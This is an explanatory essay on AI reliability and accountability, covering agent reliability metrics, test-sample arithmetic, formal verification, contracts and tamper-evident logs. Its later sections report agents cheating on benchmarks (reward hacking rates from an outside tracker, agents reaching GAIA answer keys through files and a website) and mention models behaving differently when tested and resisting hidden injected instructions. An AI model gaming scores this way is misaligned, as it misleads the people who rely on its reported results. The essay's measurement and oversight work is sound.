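# AI reliability and AI accountability, and internal versus external routes to trustworthy models

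## What reliability, accountability, internal and external mean

An AI system is reliable when it consistently does its job correctly. Reliability is a property of the system's behaviour, and engineers measure it. A system is accountable when some person or organisation has to explain what it did and answer for the result. Accountability is a relation between people, and its study draws more on politics and moral philosophy than on engineering.

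Many of the systems discussed here are language models, which produce text a fragment at a time. The developer is the organisation that builds the model. It first trains the model on a very large body of text to learn general patterns of language. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) describes the stages that follow, in which the developer adapts the model with smaller sets of examples and with human ratings that steer it towards answers people prefer. An agent is a model connected to software tools. The model writes a command, such as one to search a mailbox, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. The deployer is the organisation that puts a model or an agent to use, and may be a different company from the developer.

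### Reliability

The standard engineering definition of reliability, given in the international electrical engineering vocabulary Electropedia (*reliability*, 2015), is the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval under given conditions. The conditions include how people operate the item, how hard they drive it, its surroundings and its maintenance. In *Reliability*, Adams of NASA counts a reliability statement as complete only when it gives a probability, an intended function, a time and a set of conditions. One of Adams's examples is a navigation set with a probability of 0.9991 of meeting its requirements for the next ten hours of flight. "Our product is 99.9% reliable" is incomplete because it gives only the probability.

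In the simplest mathematical case, failures arrive at a constant rate λ. The probability that an item is still working at time t is then

R(t) = exp(-λt)

and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends this model for the long middle stretch of a product's life, when early defects have already shown themselves and wear has not set in. For a device with a mean life of 100 hours, λ is 0.01 per hour, and the chance of getting through a ten-hour job is exp(-0.1), or 0.905. The chance of reaching the full 100 hours is only about 0.37.

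Adams compares that device with a second one that has the same mean life of 100 hours and whose lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours. The second device is more reliable over a ten-hour job, with a reliability of 0.988. Over 130 hours, the first device is more likely to still be running, so a buyer cannot choose between them on mean life alone.

The definition of reliability does not depend on hours, which make little sense for a chatbot. Adams gives the example of a car starter, for which engineers count demands instead of running time. Requests to a model can be counted the same way. If each step of an agent's task succeeds with probability 0.99, the steps fail independently and one bad step ruins the task, a task of 50 steps succeeds about 61% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because a model that mishandles one type of question may mishandle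 it nearly every time, so its failures fall mostly on the people who ask that question. Reliability measures for agents have to account for such repeated failures.

Accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right, is different from reliability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) imagine an image classifier for skin cancer with a tested accuracy of 94%. Two different classifiers could have that accuracy. One might err on random photographs, so that a second photograph of the same lesion would usually be classified correctly, while the other might err on every photograph of one uncommon kind of lesion, and a patient with that lesion would get the wrong answer however often they tried.

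Scaramuzza (2025), in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems*, quotes a textbook definition of robustness as the ability of software to react appropriately to abnormal conditions. Cooper and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include behaving as expected in ordinary conditions. Speech recognition that works in a quiet office but fails in a noisy kitchen is not robust, though it may be reliable if the stated condition was a quiet office.

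The usual reference for safety is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. It defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. For example, a delivery robot that stops whenever a sensor flickers is safe but unreliable.

All of this assumes that somebody has settled what "correct" means. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail either by departing from its specification or because the specification poorly describes what the system was for. AI makes the second kind of failure much more common. Kroll (2020) points out in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that people tend to use AI where they cannot write the rule down, as with recognising objects in pictures. Any reliability figure for a chatbot therefore depends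 on somebody's decision about which answers count as good, which is easier to dispute than whether a starter motor turned over.

### Accountability

Much recent writing on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens asked how to establish whether the European Union had an accountability deficit. He found that people used the word for almost anything good in government, including transparency, efficiency, fairness and integrity. He defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

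Scholars disagree about that last element, since some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes answering to someone from volunteering information. Besides fines, consequences can include a minister's resignation or damage to an official's reputation on television. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure that parliament then acts on.

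Accountability in Bovens's sense requires more than transparency. A company that publishes a long account of its model's safety tests has supplied information that a forum would need, but it is not accountable until someone can question it about that account and it can face consequences for a bad answer. Accountability also differs from control. A regulator with the power to switch a system off controls it, but accountability begins only when the developer has to explain itself.

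Computer scientists often use "accountability" in a much narrower sense. Avižienis and colleagues list it as a secondary attribute of security and define it as "availability and integrity of the identity of the person who performed an operation". This means there is a trustworthy record of who did what. A hospital's database meets this standard if it records which nurse's login opened a patient's file, even if nobody ever reads the entry.

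The two senses are easy to confuse, and a company could satisfy the narrower one while appearing to promise the broader. Kroll sensibly connects them, arguing that a forum needs faithful records to judge conduct, but that records do little for accountability if people ignore them or never act on them. The forum can use a record of identity to find out whom to call. If an agent acted, the record may not help even with that, because it names a piece of software, and a model cannot answer to the forum.

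### Why computing erodes accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computing was eroding accountability. The essay starts from the idea that people are to blame for a harm when they caused it and their action was faulty, and that they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. According to *Opening the sources of accountability*, a later essay on open-source software, Nissenbaum acknowledged that reliability and safe design were getting effective attention, but worried that it was becoming less clear who was accountable.

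Cooper and colleagues revisit the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described. The first is many hands. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, teams build separate modules and borrow others from outside, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail. The second is the habit of calling errors "bugs" and treating them as unavoidable, which makes them, in Nissenbaum's phrase, the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". The third is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability. Software firms claim the rights of owners but use their licence terms to disclaim responsibility for harm.

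The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, in the same year, is an example of the problem of many hands. Kroll recounts that thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine the rocket no longer needed crashed while converting a number to a format too small to hold it. The standby copy crashed first, then the active copy, which was running the same computation. The direct losses were about $370 million. The inquiry spread responsibility over programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and managers, and no individual answered directly for the failure. Kroll does not think this was necessarily a failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency was plainly responsible as an organisation and its engineering practice changed. Bovens would call that corporate accountability, in which the forum holds the organisation to account without trying to establish who inside it did what.

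Machine learning makes the first two barriers worse. Small companies build on models that large companies trained, so each contributor may be relying on the work of many others. Errors are also easier to excuse. A programmer in 1996 who called a mistake inevitable was often avoiding responsibility, whereas a statistical model really will sometimes misclassify. Cooper and colleagues worry that developers can still use this fact to avoid responsibility.

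Nissenbaum proposed two remedies: an explicit standard of care for software, and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if it was not at fault. *Opening the sources of accountability* accepts the first but rejects the second as unjust, because some bugs are programming errors while others arise because the world differs from the designers' picture of it. An American missile warning system once mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack, and the essay argues that its engineers should not be held responsible for that in the way they would be for careless code. This exemption is reasonable in the moon case but much harder to accept for machine learning, where it would excuse a great many errors, since gaps between the training data and the world are among their most common causes. Cooper and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that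 what counts as inevitable changes, and that as tools improve, a bug that was once unavoidable can come to count as negligence.

### Neither property implies the other

A system can be reliable, accountable, both, or neither. One example of both is a bank's AI software for reading handwritten cheques. The software is reliable because it almost never misreads an amount, and it is accountable because, when it does, the bank must explain itself to the customer and an ombudsman can press the bank to pay.

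The skin-cancer classifier, put into a phone app, could be reliable without being accountable. Suppose it is right 94% of the time, as promised. Someone whose melanoma it missed writes to the company, and the company replies that it expected some errors. That is true, and the matter ends there if nobody can demand a better answer.

A shop's chatbot is unreliable if it misstates the returns policy in one conversation out of ten. The shop is still accountable for the chatbot if it has to honour what the chatbot told people and a small-claims court can enforce this. A free homework app that gives different answers to the same sum on different days is also unreliable, but if its maker is anonymous and users have nobody to complain to, nobody is accountable for it.

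Scaramuzza surveyed the engineers and developers of a chatbot at a European technology lab, who reported, among other lessons, that robustness does not guarantee accountable deployment. These are a handful of opinions from one project, so they illustrate the point more than they prove it.

Reliability and accountability can still reinforce each other. Bovens notes that officials who expect a hostile judgement adjust their policies in advance, and a company that expects to pay for errors has a similar reason to reduce them. Conversely, Cooper and colleagues argue that work on robustness obliges researchers to state exactly what they expect of a model, which gives a forum a standard to judge it against. For example, a shop that has never measured its chatbot's error rate cannot tell a court whether a wrong answer was rare or typical.

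### Two questions inside "internal versus external"

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted, and trust as accepted dependence. People can accept dependence without justification, sometimes because they have no alternative. There are two broad ways to justify trust in an AI model. The internal route works on the model itself, by training its behaviour or reading its internal states. The external route checks the model from outside, through proofs, tests, audits and the monitoring of deployed systems.

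"Internal" and "external" can describe either which part of a system is checked or who checks it, the developer or an outsider. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system's external state, which its users can perceive, from the internal state behind it. For a language model, the external state is roughly its text and actions, and the internal state includes its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Developers and outsiders can each check either state.

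| | The developer runs the check | An outsider runs the check |
|---|---|---|
| **The check looks inside the model** | A company trains a probe, a small classifier that reads its model's activations, to flag harmful requests | An auditor whom the company has given access to the model's internals searches them for signs of a hidden aim |
| **The check looks at behaviour** | A company puts thousands of dangerous requests to its model before release and counts the refusals | A journalist sends a public chatbot the same loan question under different names and compares the replies |

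Some methods fit the grid badly. Training changes a model rather than checking it. A mathematical proof about a model belongs to the external route because the argument is outside the model, but constructing the proof may require knowledge of the model's internals.

Other authors use "internal" and "external" for distinctions unrelated to who runs a check. Maghool and Ceravolo use internal validity to mean the extent to which a model's behaviour comes from intended design choices and not from confounding factors, and external validity to mean how well its performance carries over to new populations and settings. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) call a verification challenge internal when it comes from how engineers build the system, and external when it comes from sources such as an unpredictable environment or the need to win public confidence.

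The part of a system that a check examines limits what the check can find. Who runs the check matters more for accountability than for reliability. If a developer counts refusals honestly and competently, its figure is as good as anyone's, and an engineer who wants to improve the model can use it at once. A court or regulator can't rely on the figure so easily, because the party being judged produced it. Kroll's condition for real oversight is that the party under review must not be able to fake compliance, and a developer's unverified report about itself does not meet it. In-house checks can still serve accountability within a company. Bovens describes superiors calling their own staff to account inside an organisation, and a company's board can question its safety team in the same way. But people outside the company can use the checks in the top right-hand cell of the grid only if the developer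 has published the model or agreed to open it up.

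## What tests and proofs can show about reliability

AI agents are usually scored by success rate, the share of test tasks they complete when given one attempt at each. Suppose two refund agents both score 80% on ten equally common kinds of request but, like the two skin-cancer classifiers, fail differently. Agent A always gets two kinds wrong and the rest right, while agent B gets every kind right four times in five, at random. A shop could use agent A by passing those two kinds of request to staff, but that wouldn't work with agent B, which might fail on any request.

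Running each task several times tells the two agents apart. If an agent completes task t with probability p(t) on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass^k = average over tasks of p(t)^k

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p(t))^k

Pass^k is the chance of success on all k attempts, and pass@k is the chance of success on at least one. With five attempts, agent A scores 80% on both measures, while agent B scores 33% on pass^5 and 99.97% on pass@5. Pass@5 is the right measure for a programmer who can run a model five times and keep the best result, but a shop that has to get the same request right for five customers needs pass^5.

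### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control. They found that engineers in all these fields assess four properties of a system. Consistency is whether it behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions get worse. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, is how often it breaks operating rules and how much harm results.

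These dimensions comprise twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table's last column gives the range of scores across the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard.

| Dimension | Metric | Computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, averaged over tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded | 0.55–0.87 |
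| | Action mix | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | 1 minus the average share of edits that would turn one run's list of actions into another's | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
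| | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tool interfaces, divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
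| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where success is 1 and failure is 0 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst breach, over tasks that had one | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task on which all the runs agree and 0 for an even split. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The formula in the draft that circulated in February 2026 was wrong. It compared the variance of the runs with the largest variance possible at that success rate, but divided by K − 1 to calculate one and by K to calculate the other, where K is the number of runs. As a result, a task scored 1 if its K runs agreed and −1/(K − 1) if they did not, whatever the split. With five runs that is −0.25, which the software raised to 0, so an agent that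 succeeded four times in five got the same score as one that succeeded three times in five.

Four readers spotted the error, and the final version has the formula in the table, but older figures still circulate. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language summary of the February draft, gives outcome consistency as between 30% and 75%. Because of the error, those percentages are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

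High consistency alone is not a reason to choose an agent, because an agent can score well by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completes only 16.7% of its tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten of the other fourteen agents. The robustness ratios can also favor a less accurate agent. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.85, while one that stays at 20% scores a perfect 1.

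For calibration, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded, sort the answers into bins by confidence, and compute

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in a bin and N is the total. Say an agent reports 80% confidence on 50 tasks and completes 40 of them, then reports 95% on another 50 and completes 35. The gap is zero in one bin and 0.25 in the other, so its calibration is 0.875. A well-calibrated agent can still be useless at flagging its own failures. One that reports 70% confidence on every task, and succeeds on 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated and gives nobody any idea which results to double-check. That is why discrimination is a separate metric, and the scores on it are poor. A coin toss would get about 0.5, and the most accurate agent on the dashboard, at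 80.0%, gets 0.54.

### What the tests found

The February draft covered 14 models, and the final version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that must browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

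The researchers ran every task five times, with randomness in the model's word choice set to zero where the provider allowed it. They had another model reword each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

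Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but often had trouble when the same request was reworded. They tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task. Recent models broke rules much less often, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations.

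How small the reliability gain looks depends partly on the comparison. The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges from 0.69 for the lowest-scoring agent to 0.87 for the highest. That gain is modest next to accuracies that range from 16.7% to 80.0%, but it cuts the shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Some of the gain may also reflect higher accuracy. Predictability is measured by the Brier score alone, and an agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The overall score is therefore less independent of accuracy than the researchers intend, and the results for single metrics are more informative.

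They keep safety out of the average altogether, which seems right. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of those breaches)

and an agent that broke a rule in 2% of tasks, always with the maximum severity of 1, would score 0.98. Nobody who had just lost a customer database would find that number reassuring. The severity figures are less comforting than the low breach rates, too. For ten of the 15 agents the harm score lies between 0.39 and 0.50, so the average breach was of medium severity or somewhat worse.

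The GAIA results from February need particular caution because the team discovered, while preparing the final version, that agents could reach the answers. Some answers were in a file the agent could open, file paths contained the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosted the answer key. The team closed all three routes. After these fixes, Princeton University researchers still found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Scores also vary widely with the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. The dashboard includes no model newer than mid-2026, so the consistency of the strongest current models is an open question.

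### How many clean runs it takes

Small failure rates matter because agents take many steps. On the same assumptions, the agent that had a 0.99 chance of success per step and finished about 61% of its 50-step tasks would finish only about 37% (0.99^100) of 100-step tasks. To finish 99% of them, it would need a failure rate of about one in ten thousand per step. Real agents sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which improves their chance of finishing, but sometimes they build on it instead.

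Testing can establish rates like that, but the price goes up quickly. Suppose a tester runs an agent n times on independent, representative tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. The largest p that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

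If a model completes n independent test runs without a failure, a tester can say with about 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 such runs, that limit is 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

The benchmarks above are far too small for this. A perfect score on τ-bench's 26 tasks would only show that the failure rate is below about 11%, and a perfect score on GAIA's 165 tasks would only show that it is below about 1.8%. Running each task five times doesn't give five times as much evidence, because an agent that can do a task once will probably do it again, and the repeats give no evidence about tasks outside the set.

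Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which members of the same team sent to the US standards agency NIST, suggests that agents working alone in critical infrastructure will need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating those rates takes 3,000 to 300,000 runs without a failure, which a large company could manage. Testing alone cannot establish aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, because that would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of flying.

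In early 2026, Rabanser and colleagues doubted that agents were on course for those rates. A straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in about three years, but they expected each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They acknowledged that this was a guess. The amount of testing needed to check reliability, however, can be calculated, and it rises tenfold with each extra nine whether or not the agents improve.

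The 3/n rule also depends heavily on the test runs being representative of real use. Customers phrase things in ways testers don't think of, attackers deliberately look for the worst case, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently in use. Updating the model restarts the count, because the old runs are evidence about the old version. Someone also has to check each of three million runs for failures. If an automated judge does this and overlooks one type of failure, more runs won't help.

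### An outside count of cheating

In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan published test results on reward hacking, or cheating, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A simple success rate would count many such runs as successes.

Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating is one of 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, and the models rank differently on others. For example, two of Google's Gemini 4 models were best at resisting instructions that attackers hid in material the model was reading.

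Even the lowest of these rates is high for an agent that works all day. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says that agents get chances to cheat many times a day and that the rate to aim for is very close to zero. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of its chances has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 independent chances. At 4.1%, the probability is over 98%.

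These calculations hold only if the rates carry over from the scenarios to ordinary work, which is doubtful. Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of the ways to cheat. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model has a slight tendency to cheat in every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A deployer could fix the second problem much more easily.

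Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models the tracker covers, but those models were among the worst for cheating, so there's no obvious sign of favouritism. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cheating separately, counting a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or takes an action that the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses a language model to check the record of each run, and treats its rates as lower bounds because this check may miss cases.

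### Proof instead of sampling

A mathematical proof can cover every case, while testing always leaves some untried. For example, a loop might copy characters into a block of memory with n places, numbered 0 to n − 1. The loop starts at place 0, moves up by one each time, and writes only while the place number is below n, so it never writes before the start of the block or past its end. This argument holds for every n and every possible text.

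Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to real software and has three parts. The specification states exactly what the program must do, in a logical language. The proof shows step by step that the program meets the specification. The proof checker is a program that checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

A proof checker examines every step, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. This suits language models, which are good at producing long technical text but sometimes get it wrong. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model can produce nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one.

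In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude, and released the proof as code for a proof checker called Lean. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* puts the release at about 175,000 files. Because Lean could check the steps, people didn't have to read every file, but they still had to confirm that the code stated the right theorem and relied on no hidden assumptions. Two Lean organisations reviewed the code and were confident that the proof was correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

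### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the same approach on everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that verifying a program has historically taken experts years, which ruled it out for most projects. Claude wrote the proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

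The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for this kind of testing. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. Claude turned these tests into exact statements and proved them, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proofs.

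EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could never have tried more than a tiny fraction of them.

Some of the statements were false at first because the libraries had bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several that years of testing had missed. Triggering one, in an image decoder, took an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which fuzzing was unlikely ever to supply. Claude repaired bugs it found and then proved the repaired versions.

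The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones have other processors, which run different machine code. The guarantee also excludes programs that use the library in ways the fuzz test didn't. A program can also be wrong without crashing, so an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down could pass.

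### Where a proof can fail

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. For example, a company might let an agent make payments through a separate piece of software, and prove that this software never sends a payment above $200 without a manager's approval. This guarantee is very useful because it holds whatever text the model produces. But the agent could still send fifty payments of $199 to the same account, for a total of $9,950. The proof would still be valid, because the company specified a limit on each payment when it meant to limit the total.

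Kleppmann expects this to become the hard part of verification as AI takes over writing proofs. Readers also need to know how much of a system the proof covers. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in a system that engineers had advertised as undergoing formal verification in Lean. The verification had established strong properties for parts of the system, but a customer who saw only "formally verified" might well have assumed it covered the rest.

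Proof checkers can also have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one in Lean's core in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. This is a smaller worry than a bad specification, because many people rely on the same checker and look for its mistakes, while only two people may have read the specification for one company's payment software.

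None of this work proves that a language model behaves well. A model is a program, so in principle one can prove things about it, but nobody knows how to write a specification for good behaviour. "Give good medical advice" is not an exact requirement in the way that "never write outside this block of memory" is, and as Kroll observed, people turn to AI largely for jobs whose rules they can't write down. For now, proofs can help secure the software around a model, including the tools through which an agent acts, but evidence about the model's own behaviour in open-ended use has to come mostly from tests.

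### Turning a result into a promise

A failure rate or a proof becomes a standard when someone promises to meet it and someone else can hold them to it. Suppliers of online services often promise in their contracts that the service will be available for, say, 99.9% of each month, and owe the customer money back if it isn't. In Bovens's terms, the customer is a forum that can impose a consequence.

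A contract for an agent could work the same way, but "the agent will be 99% reliable" would be as incomplete as the product claim that Adams criticised. The contract has to state the task, the kinds of request, the period and who does the counting. It also needs more than one measure. If the supplier promised only consistency, an agent that refused every refund would meet the target. Rabanser and colleagues themselves warn that suppliers can game such metrics.

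An agent needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. Princeton University researchers argue that one that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if nobody does. They recommend that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves testing, and retest it regularly, since an update can make a model less reliable. They also argue that businesses have reason to insist on such terms, because a company can expect to be held responsible for what its agent tells customers, whatever its supplier promised, after a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada in 2024 over its chatbot's statements.

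Even when a reliability target is clear, a supplier and a customer can disagree about whether a test shows that it was met. Suppose the supplier promises a failure rate of at most 1%, and the customer checks 300 random conversations and finds six failures, or 2%. The supplier can plausibly blame bad luck, since an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would produce six or more failures in about 8% of such samples. If the customer found 60 failures in 3,000 conversations, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation. A well-drafted contract therefore fixes the sample size in advance and states whether the limit applies to the failure rate in the sample or to the agent's underlying rate.

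A proved property avoids this dispute. The customer can run the checker on its own computer and see whether the proof passes, without arguing about a sample or trusting the supplier. Any dispute is then about the specification. In the $199 example, a supplier that had promised only the limit on each payment kept its word, and whoever agreed to that wording bears the loss. Customers who accept a proof in place of a test record should have someone read the specification as carefully as a lawyer reads the rest of the contract.

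All these promises concern a particular model, and a customer who sends requests over the internet can't normally tell which model answers them. A supplier could test an expensive model and quietly serve a cheaper one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or text fragments, takes about 17 seconds. Producing it takes about 72 times as much computation as ordinary service, so a supplier would more plausibly do it for a sample of replies than for all of them. The proof would let a customer with a complaint establish which model wrote the reply, but it doesn't show whether the reply was any good.

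## Logs and identities: the records that both need

Suppose a customer returns one of ten $45 headsets, and a shop's AI customer-service agent refunds $450. An engineer has to find out why, to keep the agent from doing it again. Somebody also has to answer for the extra $405, perhaps to the shop's owner or in court. Both tasks start from the same records. In the table, the principal is the person or firm the agent acts for.

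| Record | Use in fixing the fault | Use in establishing who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Rerunning the case on the same model, and checking whether an update caused the error | Identifying the model's developer, and whether it changed the model without notice |
| Prompt, including the shop's standing instructions | Finding ambiguous instructions or a misleading request | Establishing what the shop told the agent to do and what the customer asked for |
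| Tool calls and their results | Checking whether the order system returned the wrong price or the agent misread the right one | Proving that the refund went out, when, and for how much |
| Permissions | Finding out why nothing blocked a refund of that size | Identifying who let the agent pay out $450 |
| Approvals | Checking whether a reviewer saw the amount and missed the mistake | Identifying the reviewer and what the reviewer saw |
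| Principal | Rarely needed | Identifying the firm that has to deal with the claim |

If one agent reads the request and another pays the refund, the shop also needs to log the messages between them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a record of the full chain of actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs as a foundational control, because investigators need it to reconstruct how a failure happened.

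### How a hash chain reveals changes

A court has little reason to trust a log that the shop could have edited after the complaint arrived. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes when the text does. The logging software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so the last fingerprint depends on the whole log.

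A toy version is simple enough to work out by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from zero.

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 had said $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer returns a headset that cost $45 | 45 | 045 | 045 |
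| 2. Agent refunds $450 | 450 | 765 | 360 |
| 3. Agent closes the case at 14:05 | 1405 | 760 | 925 |

The second fingerprint is 7 × 45 + 450 = 765. The third comes from 7 × 765 + 1405 = 6760, which leaves 760.

Now an employee changes the refund in entry 2 to $45. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 360 for that entry, but the log has 765. If the employee also changes the 765 to 360, entry 3 no longer fits, because its fingerprint should now be 925. To hide the edit, the employee has to replace every fingerprint from entry 2 to the end of the log. The chain is then consistent, and nobody can detect the edit from the log alone. But someone outside the shop who had kept the old final fingerprint, 760, would see that it no longer matches the log.

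The toy function is too weak for real use because the employee could also change the closing time to 02:40. Since 7 × 360 + 240 = 2760, the final fingerprint would again be 760. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement text with the same fingerprint.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, used this method in a system for networks of computers whose owners may not trust each other. Their formula is

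h_k = H(h_(k−1) ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

where H is the hash function, s_k is the entry's sequence number, t_k is its type, c_k is its content, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Each computer signs its latest fingerprint with a private key and gives it to the computers it exchanges messages with. The signature commits the computer to that entry and to everything before it. If its owner later produces a log that doesn't match, whoever holds the signed fingerprint can prove the tampering to a third party.

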